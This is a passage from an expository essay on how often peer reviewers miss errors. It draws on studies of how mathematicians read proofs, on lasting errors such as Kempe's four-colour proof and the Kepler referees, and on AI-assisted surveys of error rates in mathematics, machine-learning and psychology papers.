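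Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. In a philosophy seminar talk, *Mathematical proof*, Giaquinto (2016) argued that the data do not support the stronger conclusion that no objective standard exists. People can apply different standards even if one of them is correct.

For these short arguments, different standards probably explain most of the disagreement, because the same kind of reader caught the clear mistakes every time. But a lenient standard can also cause readers to miss errors. A reader who accepts a gap assumes that somebody could fill it, and misses an error if the missing step is false. Nick Katz attended Wiles's lecture course on his proof without noticing the flaw that Katz's question later exposed.

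### How mathematicians read

Inglis and Alcock also used cameras hidden in the screen to record where their participants looked. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and mathematicians spent 45%. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with about 53 times for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, the mathematicians looked back and forth particularly often where one line needed a justification from the line before. They seem to have put more effort than the students into working out why each step followed.

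When the mathematicians in Weber's study could not see why a step followed, they sometimes tested examples or settled for an informal argument instead of trying to prove it. Testing examples quickly catches some false statements. Anyone who tests the statement about remainders will probably try 5, which fits, and then 9, which doesn't. Testing is much less useful when counterexamples are rare, or when a statement is true but the author has not justified it.

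Mathematicians' descriptions of their own reading are not very reliable. Several of Weber's participants said they first read a proof quickly to get an overview. In a 2014 survey by Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. But in the Loughborough recordings, mathematicians spent, on average, half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said afterwards that she typically scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed she had not.

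These proofs may have been too short to need skimming, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts reading entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. Readers' instructions may not matter much either. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in reading behaviour between people asked to check a proof and those asked to understand one.

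This matters because nearly all the evidence about refereeing comes from what mathematicians say they do.

### What referees check

The editors and referees Greiffenhagen interviewed described reading selectively. One had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Referees pay more attention when a result seems too strong, when the methods seem too weak to prove it, or when a careful author suddenly gives less detail. One said he usually finds mistakes by noticing a small lemma that doesn't fit with what he knows about the area.

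Three smaller studies, which Greiffenhagen summarises, all found that referees differ in how much they check. Christian Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors in 2010. Only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof, and about half thought referees did this well. Mejía-Ramos and Weber asked 54 mathematicians about their own refereeing and found that they differed on matters such as whether to check every detail or trust certain authors. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically compared a result with what they already knew and checked it in detail only if it looked surprising or suspicious.

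These samples are too small to give reliable percentages, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees talked mostly about higher-ranked journals. Some thought lower-ranked journals hardly referee papers at all, while one thought they might referee better because their referees get fewer requests and have more time.

Experts who read selectively check the parts of a proof where they know errors are likely. This is probably the best use of limited time, but it leaves the routine parts of the paper largely unchecked. If a referee skips 50 independent steps because each seems 99% likely to be right, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong.

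Experts can also satisfy themselves that a lemma is true without checking the author's proof of it. Leading journals often ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on a paper's importance and leave the detailed checking to younger ones. One editor explained that older referees who can see how to prove a lemma tend to move on without reading the proof in the paper. That proof may contain a faulty method that the author uses again elsewhere.

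Most mathematics papers have only one referee, so nobody else is likely to catch what that person skips. Editors often can't tell how much the referee checked. Some referees write sketchy reports or comment only on the first half of the paper. One editor said that when this happens after a long wait, he usually, if grudgingly, publishes the paper anyway.

### Trust in the author

Referees in mathematics usually know who wrote the paper, and many check less carefully when they trust the author. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) suggests that the author's identity can affect how mathematicians judge a proof. The researchers gave nine mathematicians three short undergraduate proofs with some details missing, such as the definition of a new variable. They first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture,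 and later that a student had written them. Most accepted the colleague's version and were more critical of the identical text from a student. One said she had read the colleague's proof assuming that it would be "correct and good".

The effect may be smaller than it looks. The mathematicians always saw the student version second, after reading the proof once, and they had to give that version a mark out of ten. A teacher marking homework also wants to know whether the student understands the missing step, but wouldn't doubt that a colleague does. The omissions were harmless, so the experiment is better evidence that standards change with the author than that trust makes people miss errors.

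Trusting an expert can be rational. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that mathematicians sometimes become convinced of a result on somebody's authority, and that whether they should depends partly on how good the authority is. Greiffenhagen's interviewees made similar distinctions. They trusted authors within their own specialities, checked more carefully when an author moved into a new area, and remembered who wrote sloppy papers. They checked recent PhDs' work most closely because these authors had no track record. One editor argued that refereeing would break down if referees had to check every paper to the same standard.

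As an invented example, suppose that 10% of newcomers' papers contain a major error and referees catch 80% of those errors, while 2% of established authors' papers contain one and referees catch only 20%. Then 2% of newcomers' submissions would pass review with a major error, compared with 1.6% of established authors' submissions. The established authors' rate would be slightly lower even though referees miss four times as large a share of their errors.

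The main danger is that good mathematicians' errors are hard to see. One editor said the most difficult cases are papers by very good mathematicians on technical subjects, where everybody believes the result but the proof fails in a deep and subtle way. Referees are less inclined to check these papers further because the author has a strong reputation and the theorem is plausible.

Editors may also ask an author to suggest someone who has already read the paper carefully and can vouch that it is correct. They consider this acceptable because they see correctness as objective. But even an honest colleague who has discussed the proof with its author may share the author's blind spots.

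### Gaps and outright mistakes

Referees report gaps much more often than outright mistakes. Many reports end with a long list of typing errors and other trivial slips, and many ask for more detail. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had not come across many mistakes that destroy the result. Submitted papers may rarely contain such mistakes, or referees may rarely find them. Referee reports alone can't show which, because they include only the mistakes that referees noticed.

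Some reported gaps are false alarms. One referee wrote in a second report that the result now seemed straightforward and he was not sure why he had objected to the proof before. Authors can usually fill a gap by explaining more, though the repair sometimes forces changes elsewhere in the paper and creates new problems. Occasionally nobody can tell whether a proof is valid. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe the proof but could not find a mistake in it.

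Referees also sometimes miss serious mistakes. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen that he found one the referee had missed while reading the page proofs of his own paper for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. He withdrew the paper, and somebody else proved the theorem two years later.

None of these studies measured what share of planted errors referees find in research-length proofs. The Loughborough experiment is the closest, but its participants knew that their only task was to judge a few lines of elementary mathematics. A referee has to decide which parts of a long paper to read closely, often while trusting its author and expecting the theorem to be true. I expect referees to miss a much larger share of errors under those conditions, but these studies don't show how much larger.

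## How many errors get past review into published papers?

Almost every published paper contains a mistake, but mistakes that undermine a main conclusion are much rarer. In mathematics, the best estimate is that about 6% of new papers have a major error, but referees had not yet seen most of the papers behind that figure. Most of the recent estimates come from AI checkers, which also make mistakes, so these are more reliable when people have confirmed the reported errors. None of these figures shows how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows how many flawed papers reviewers stopped.

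### Two errors that lasted for years

According to the four colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records that William Story of Johns Hopkins University read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it.

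Kempe's method was to leave one country blank and recolour the countries around it until a colour became free. If the blank country had four neighbours, coloured red, yellow, green and blue in that order, he followed the adjoining red and green countries out from the red neighbour. If this chain didn't reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green throughout it, which turned the red neighbour green and freed red for the blank country. If the chain did reach the green neighbour, it formed a ring with the blank country that separated the yellow neighbour from the blue one, so he could safely swap yellow and blue on one side of the ring to free a colour.

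A blank country with five neighbours sometimes needs two colour swaps. Kempe made both at once, and Robin Wilson, a historian of the problem, explains that this step fails. Each swap is safe on its own, but one may turn a red country blue while the other turns a green country blue. If those two countries share a border, the colouring is no longer valid.

Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, pointed out the flaw in Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem in 1890. By then, Kempe had published two improved versions of the proof, and the physicist Peter Tait had written two papers on the subject that contained other basic errors. Kempe reported the mistake to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not repair it. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the same flaw, apparently without knowing that Heawood had. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer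 in 1976.

The second, more recent case comes from *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in which Voevodsky (2014) described two mistakes in his own work. The first was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the basis of a new branch of geometry. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, and none of them noticed anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another leading mathematician, took notes and checked every step. Only then did Voevodsky discover that a key lemma was false. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications and published the corrected argument in 2006.

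Voevodsky's other error lasted longer. In 1989 he and Michael Kapranov published a theorem, and in October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that it could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Simpson had a counterexample but could not show where their proof went wrong, so other mathematicians could not tell which paper contained the mistake. They stopped using the theorem, but nobody pressed Voevodsky or Kapranov about it. Voevodsky believed it until the autumn of 2013, when he concluded, as he told Nautilus, that it was "plainly wrong".

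Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. This matches what referees told Greiffenhagen about their own habits. It also means that many people can use a result that none of them has verified.

We can't estimate how common such errors are from these cases, because people remember them for being striking. But errors can survive for years in work that experts read closely. The error in Kempe's proof lasted 11 years, the one in Voevodsky's lemma about seven, and the one in his theorem with Kapranov 24. A count of the known errors in papers from the last few years will therefore be too low.

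### Errors in new mathematics papers

Researchers can get around that delay by checking a sample of papers themselves, which AI has made affordable. The largest recent survey with a clear severity scale is a search for counterexamples in arXiv papers, which Gehrunger described on Proofs and Prompts. He and his colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to run it for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. He gave the results as percentages, which correspond to the numbers of papers below.

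| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |
| Edge case: the intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |

In the earlier group, nearly two thirds of the papers had a main theorem that was false if read literally, but only one in 16 needed its central claim reworked. Gehrunger writes that the team verified each counterexample before classifying it, but doesn't say whether people or a model did this. A counterexample is easier to check than a complaint that a proof is unclear. However, a search for counterexamples would have missed the error in Kempe's proof, because the theorem he was trying to prove, that no map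 needs five colours, is true.

The rate fell from 6% to 1.5%, but the later figure represents only two papers out of 137. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer such papers only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gehrunger thinks some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in those two months, and colleagues had told him that these checks sometimes catch serious mistakes. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly written by AI, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-written arguments.

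The smaller categories give slight support to the first explanation. Minor errors fell by about half, but edge cases fell by only a fifth. An author who gets a list of problems from an AI model will probably fix a wrong constant but may not bother to exclude a trivial case. If the checker had instead become worse at reading these papers, there would be less reason to expect edge cases to fall by so much less than minor errors.

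Even if authors' own checks explain the whole fall, the number of errors may have fallen by less than the survey suggests. Authors who checked their papers with a model similar to MathArena's removed the errors that such a model can find. The errors it can't find would remain, and the survey would not count them before or after the fall.

### The Annals of Mathematics

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, give some idea of how accurate the theorems are in one of the most selective mathematics journals. For 50 papers published there since 2020, they translated the statements of the main theorems, but not the proofs, into Lean by hand. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. AI models then compared each translation with the paper, and people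 reviewed everything the models reported.

In seven of the 50 papers (14%), the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked a necessary assumption. The team describes almost all of these slips as trivial. One paper, by Petter Brändén and June Huh, has a theorem about polynomials in *n* variables and allows *n* to be zero. With no variables and degree two, one of the sets in the theorem is empty when it should not be. Another paper states an inequality involving the logarithm of a quantity ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the inequality would require a positive number to be less than or equal to zero.

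The missing conditions are unlikely to mislead anyone who uses these theorems, and most would count as edge cases in MathArena's survey. A referee may well have noticed some and thought them not worth mentioning. The 14% therefore shows how often good mathematicians leave an obvious condition unstated, and has little to do with major errors.

The project also produced better evidence about major errors. By 2 October 2026, outside teams using AI had submitted proofs that Lean accepted for 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions restored. At least 80% of the main theorems are therefore true as intended. The other ten had no formal proof yet, which is no reason to think they are false. An accepted proof doesn't show that the published proof was right, since a team could have proved the theorem in a different way, as Appel and Haken did for the four colour theorem after Kempe's proof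 failed.

Of the 207 papers published in the period, Browning and colleagues chose those whose theorems were easiest to state in Lean. They covered eight of the 13 papers in combinatorics but none of the 16 on Lie groups, because Lean's library still lacks many of the definitions those papers need. Subjects with longer chains of definitions may have more errors, or more unstated conventions, than the sample suggests.

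### A much larger survey with weaker checks

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) covered far more papers. An AI system tried to prove each paper's results itself, compared its proofs with the author's and judged both. The share of papers in which it reported an error varied a good deal by field.

| Field | Papers | Reported errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
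| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

Rivin, a mathematician at Temple University, discusses several examples but does not report that people systematically checked the flags. He also does not grade the errors by severity. The flags behind the 11.4% rate could therefore be mostly false alarms, or mostly slips like those in the *Annals*.

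The showcase examples also give reason for caution. The history category includes translations of old papers, and the system reported errors in seven by Leonhard Euler, who died in 1783. In four of the seven, its verdict was that both Euler and the model were wrong. In a fifth, Euler's argument was only incomplete. Because the model got the mathematics wrong in most of these examples, by the system's own verdict, somebody needs to check its other verdicts.

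The numbers are also unstable. Ten days earlier, Rivin had reported that the system found errors in 6.5% of 13,209 papers in geometric topology and in none of 93 in category theory. The later version gives 3.6% for geometric topology and 6.1% for category theory, but in its discussion Rivin still cites a 0% error rate in category theory and tries to explain why the field is so reliable. The rates changed too much between drafts for the differences between fields to be worth explaining yet.

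Another survey was very small but much better checked. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to examine a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. Some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. But he did not choose the papers at random, and he had wondered for some time whether at least one of them, his own, was correct. He also points out that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

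### Machine-learning papers

The best-documented survey of refereed papers is in machine learning. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,500 accepted papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and inconsistent numbers, and a second copy tried to remove the false alarms. The researchers told both to ignore matters of opinion, such as originality.

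The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the reported mistakes were in mathematics or formulas. Some of the others were as minor as a reference to the wrong table.

To measure the checker's precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). Many of the false alarms came from converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the checker reported the formula as wrong. Another false alarm occurred because the checker didn't apply a paper's definition of *Z*, which the author had used for something that usually has a different letter.

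To measure the detection rate, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, six to a copy. The checker found 60% of them on average. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

These two results change the estimate in opposite directions. If 83% of the 4.66 reported mistakes are real, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If it finds only 60% of those present, the average paper has about 6.5. The second calculation is shaky because it assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The first is a little shaky too, because the researchers drew their 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported something potentially serious.

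The checker reported "potentially substantive" mistakes in far fewer of the papers. It found them in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. This broad category covers any mistake that might change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. So these percentages are probably well above the share of papers with a major error.

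The errors in this category vary widely in severity. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million, which could mislead a reader but doesn't affect the paper's method. A 2021 ICLR paper claimed that a kind of neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs, but the researchers built two small graphs for which it gives the same output. The worst error was in a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control, which compared two probability distributions using a ratio that does not exist when one of them puts all its weight on a single point. The reviewers missed this error, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

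The checker's severity ratings did not always match people's. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as substantive and people rated 86, but only 62 were in both groups. One 2023 NeurIPS paper falsely claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checker rated this error minor, while the human reviewer rated it substantive. The researchers also disagreed among themselves and advise caution about the exact numbers.

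### Are the papers getting worse?

Bianchi and colleagues found more mistakes in recent papers. The average number per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS (55%), from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, and from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR. They used the same checker on every paper, so better detection cannot explain the increase.

Longer documents might explain the rise in mistakes. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file in 2024, which gave the checker more text to search. The researchers ran it again on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and the number of mistakes still rose, as did the share of papers with a substantive one. They suspect that authors and reviewers are short of time. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. But ten pages may also contain more formulas and tables than they used to,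 which would raise the count per paper even if authors were as careful as ever.

Reviewers may never have seen some of these mistakes. Authors revise their papers after acceptance, and a hurried correction can introduce a new error.

### Statistics that do not add up

Psychologists began checking papers with software well before AI models could read them. Their best-known program, statcheck, only checks p-values. A psychology paper usually reports a test result as three numbers: a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the size and design of the study) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so statcheck recalculates the p-value and compares it with the published one.

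*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports the results of running statcheck on articles from major journals. About half of the articles with usable results had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom, and about 13% had a "gross" mismatch that might have affected the statistical conclusion. In the average article, 10.6% of the p-values were inconsistent and 1.6% were grossly inconsistent. The share of inconsistent p-values had not increased since 1985, unlike the mistakes in machine learning.

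Other such surveys found somewhat different rates. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* reports at least one error in 63% of articles and a gross error in 20.5%, with large differences between journals. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* reports an inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles (39%).

Nobody needs to check statcheck's arithmetic, but the program can't identify which of the three numbers is wrong. The philosophy survey left out one article because its mismatches were so extreme. That article reported a chi-square value of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .002, but statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. With one degree of freedom, the p-value would be .002, as reported. The authors most likely printed another number, perhaps the number of participants, in place of the degrees of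 freedom. If so, the error was harmless and the conclusion was sound, even though the mismatch was of the most serious kind.

So at most 13% of the articles had a conclusion reversed by one of these slips, counting only the results that statcheck can read. The share of psychology articles with major errors of any kind could be much higher, since a badly designed experiment can still have correct arithmetic.

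These are fair examples of errors that reviewers could have caught, because all three numbers are on the page. Anyone with a calculator or a statistical table can compare them, but very few reviewers seem to have done so.

### Published code that does not run

Studies that re-run the computer code behind published results report much more alarming numbers, though most of these numbers are weak evidence that the results are wrong. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* tested code that researchers had deposited with more than 2,000 studies in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. According to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about a platform for analysing health records, 74% of the files in the statistical language R stopped with an error. After the testers fixed common problems, such as missing libraries and file locations that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still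 failed.

A program may fail on a new computer even though it worked perfectly on the author's. Code that runs without error messages may still produce different numbers from those in the paper, or reproduce the paper's numbers when they are wrong.

Attempts to reproduce the actual results are more informative, and the Dataverse paper describes two. Chang and Li tried to reproduce 67 papers from well-regarded economics journals and succeeded with 33% on their own and 43% with the authors' help. Stodden and colleagues looked at 204 papers in *Science*, obtained the materials for 44% and reproduced the findings of 26%. People did the work in both projects, but a failure could mean that data were confidential, software was unavailable or the result was wrong. The higher success rate with the authors' help shows that some of Chang and Li's failures were due only to missing instructions.

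Since reviewers rarely receive the code, these failures mostly show how much of an empirical paper lies outside what review normally covers.

### Comparing the surveys

The rates range from 1.5% to over 99%, mainly because the surveys count such different things.

| Survey | Papers | What it counts | Share of papers | Did people confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena, earlier group | Mostly unrefereed mathematics | Major errors in main theorems | 6% | Each counterexample verified, by whom is unclear |
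| MathArena, later group | Mostly unrefereed mathematics | Major errors in main theorems | 1.5% | Same |
| Browning and colleagues | *Annals of Mathematics* | Missing assumptions, mostly trivial | 14% | Yes, all |
| Rivin | Mathematics on arXiv | Errors of any severity | 3.6% to 13.6% | No systematic check |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Refereed machine learning | Any objective mistake | 99% | A sample; 83% were real |
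| Bianchi and colleagues | Refereed machine learning | Potentially substantive mistakes | 24% to 36% | A sample, with some disagreement |
| Statcheck | Refereed psychology | Any inconsistent p-value | About 50% | Arithmetic only |
| Statcheck | Refereed psychology | Gross inconsistencies | About 13% | Arithmetic only |

The much higher error rate in machine learning can't be fairly compared with the rate in mathematics, because Bianchi's team looked for mistakes anywhere in a paper, including its appendices, while MathArena looked only for false main theorems. MathArena's rate would surely have been much higher if it had counted every faulty lemma and wrong cross-reference. Current models are also much better than GPT-5 and would probably find more mistakes in the same machine-learning papers.

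### What review repaired in trial reports

All the surveys above look at papers at a single point in time. Finding out what reviewers contributed requires comparing the submitted manuscript with the published article. Few journals allow this, but a group of medical journals published by BioMed Central puts every version of a paper online with the reviewers' reports.

*Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) used these files to follow 93 trial reports through review. The researchers worked in pairs to check each version against a standard list of what a trial report should contain. The table shows how many manuscripts lacked each item when they arrived, and how many of those had it by the end.

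| Item | Missing at submission | Added during review | Still missing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 46 | 11 (24%) | 35 |
| How staff were kept from foreseeing the next allocation | 59 | 9 (15%) | 50 |
| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 (19%) | 46 |
| Sample size calculation | 41 | 9 (22%) | 32 |
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) | 21 |
| Full results for the primary outcome | 51 | 0 | 51 |
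| Important harms | 62 | 2 (3%) | 60 |

Across the first four items, which concern trial design, review repaired 40 of 203 omissions, or 20%. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (Moher and Altman, 2015) cites the study for the claim that reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies. Hopewell's team did not print that figure, but their counts for the design items agree with it.

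The 20% measures how often gaps were repaired, which is not quite the same as how often reviewers detected them. Authors or editors may have added some items without a reviewer asking, and authors sometimes ignored a request. They left the manuscript unchanged in 11 of the 30 cases where a reviewer raised sample size. But they improved the text in 27 of the 29 manuscripts where reviewers commented on randomisation or blinding, so most of the gaps in reporting those two items survived because no reviewer mentioned them.

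The sample also leaves out manuscripts that the journals rejected, some perhaps for the same omissions. An omission is less serious than an error. A trial may have randomised its patients properly even if the paper doesn't describe how, although readers can't tell whether it did.

Reviewers did better with conclusions. In 27 of the 93 reports, they got the authors to tone down a conclusion that went further than the results. In three others, a reviewer's comments led the authors to overstate the conclusion. Requests for extra analyses did the most harm. Reviewers made them for 20 manuscripts, and in 15 of those the authors added analyses without telling readers that they had not planned them before seeing the data.

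## Do length, short time and tiredness make reviewers miss more?

A longer argument gives a reviewer more chances to miss an error, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how quickly the risk grows. There is less evidence that hurried or tired reviewers miss more. Most researchers who studied reviewing time compared it with editors' ratings of the reviews, not with the number of errors reviewers found. The best experiments on inattention tested people searching for things in pictures, not checking arguments.

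### How the risk grows with length

Suppose an argument has n steps, and each step has the same chance e of containing a serious error. The argument will contain ne errors on average. If a reviewer finds each error with probability p, and the author fixes those errors, an average of ne(1 − p) will remain. With 100 steps and a 0.5% chance of an error in each, the argument starts with 0.5 errors on average. A reviewer who finds 30% of errors, roughly the average in the BMJ trial, leaves 0.35 on average.

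Before review, the chance that the argument contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, or 39% in this example. If the reviewer reports no errors, each step's chance of containing one falls from e to e(1 − p) ÷ (1 − ep), and the chance of at least one error in the whole argument falls only to 30%.

| Steps | Chance of an error with no review | After a clean report, p = 30% | After a clean report, p = 90% |
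|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 30% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 39% |

A reviewer who finds 90% of errors is far better than the average reviewer in any of the medical experiments. But if this reviewer finds no errors in an argument of 1,000 steps, the risk that it still contains one is as high as for an unreviewed argument of 100 steps. To bring the risk back down to 5%, the reviewer would have to find 99% of errors, or the author would have to make a tenth as many.

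Such a long argument would contain five errors on average, and this reviewer would find no errors only about 1% of the time. Usually the reviewer would find four or five, and the author would fix them. In this model, the chance that another error remains is still about 39%, however many the reviewer found. In practice, though, someone who finds five serious errors in a paper should suspect that its author is careless and expect more.

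The model assumes that errors occur independently, that every step is equally likely to contain one, that any error invalidates the conclusion, and that repairs never create new errors. Real arguments break all of these assumptions. An author who misunderstands a definition may make the same mistake ten times, so errors cluster in fewer papers than the model predicts. A theorem can also be true even if a step in its proof is wrong, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. The error rate of 0.5% per step is only an example, since nobody has measured the real rate.

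The model also assumes the reviewer is as good on a long argument as on a short one, which is too optimistic if time is limited. Suppose the reviewer has time to check only 100 of the 1,000 steps, finds 90% of the errors in those and trusts the rest. If the reviewer finds no errors, the chance that the argument contains one is still 99%, practically the same as with no review. The referees Greiffenhagen interviewed would do better, because they choose to check the steps where they expect trouble.

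None of the planted-error experiments described earlier varied the length of the text, so they can't show how much detection rates fall in longer papers.

### The referees of the Kepler proof

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is the most famous case of an argument too long to referee. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They reduced the problem to one ball and its neighbours, used a computer to list every arrangement that could be a counterexample, and ruled each one out by calculation.

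The manuscript of the Kepler conjecture proof was about 250 pages long, but most of the difficulty was in the computer code. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives the length of Hales's programs as well over 50,000 lines and Ferguson's as 137,000. A later computer proof of the four colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They did much of the work in a three-year seminar in Budapest. The referees couldn't inspect all the code, so they ran consistency checks, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the programs. In 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that they had found no errors and were 99% certain the proof was sound.

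The referees could not certify the proof. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that they would not be able to in the future either, because they had "run out of energy". Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared nearly eight years after he submitted it.

The manuscript was hard to referee both because it was long and because the notation and definitions in its five papers did not quite match. MacPherson had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. MacPherson later wondered whether the referees could have reached a definite answer if the manuscript had been clearer from the start.

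The referees also missed an incomplete argument, which Hales and his collaborators found while rewriting the proof in more detail after publication. The original proof treated certain regions as simple polygons without fully justifying the claim that this lost no generality. Completing the argument took a new section of about 13 pages. Most of the other corrections they listed were minor.

The gap affected a part of the proof called the main estimate. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe an error in the original proof of that estimate as the most significant one they found. By then they had checked a complete proof by computer, which took about 20 years of work in total, and corrected hundreds of small errors. We can't calculate a miss rate from those errors because the proof they checked was a heavily rewritten version, so the referees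 had not necessarily seen all of them.

The referees were therefore right about the theorem, and their 99% was reasonable as a judgement of whether the conjecture was true, but less reliable as a judgement of whether the written proof was complete. The editors of the journal issue that carried the full proof wrote that detailed checks of specific assertions had found them essentially correct every time. In a very long proof, many errors could remain even if every such check succeeds. Suppose a proof has 10,000 assertions and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. Referees who checked 300 assertions chosen at random would still find no errors about 5% of the time.

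### How long reviewers spend on a paper

Few reviewers spend close to that long. Those in the BMJ trial averaged just under two hours. The standard deviation for the last paper was about 70 minutes, according to the figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, so some reviewers must have spent several times as long as others on the same text.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar times. In an older survey cited in *How to peer review a manuscript* (Moher, 2025), 234 reviewers for the *American Journal of Public Health* typically spent 2.4 hours on a review.

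Mathematicians take longer, typically eight to ten hours, and their times vary even more. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that spending 50 hours on a paper was "not unusual", and another remembered spending about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing one paper. One referee reported reading a dense 53-page paper over several months. A nine-hour review of that paper would have allowed about ten minutes a page, which is not much for new mathematics.

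*What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (Black, van Rooyen and colleagues, 1998) compared how long BMJ reviewers spent on their reviews with ratings of their quality. Quality rose with time spent up to three hours, but not beyond.

This doesn't show that a reviewer who finished in one hour would have done better by spending three, because more conscientious reviewers may both spend longer and write better reports. The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because reviewers who take five hours may read slowly or have received a difficult paper.

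Ratings are also a poor measure of careful checking. A reviewer who spends an extra three hours confirming that a calculation is correct may have nothing to add to the report, so the rating won't rise even though the paper is now more reliable. In mathematics, where following the argument can take days, extra time probably keeps helping well past three hours.

An experiment could test whether having less time makes reviewers miss more errors by giving reviewers of the same flawed paper different amounts of time. None of the 22 randomised trials pooled in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* did this. Three tried to speed up reviewing, but by having editors screen manuscripts first or contact reviewers before sending the paper. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 experiments on peer review and found that researchers rarely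 measured cost or delay directly.

### Reading speed in code review

Software engineers have better data on reading speed, because a defect a reviewer misses often turns up later when somebody compiles or tests the program. Code is also fairly similar to a proof, since one wrong line can make the whole thing fail.

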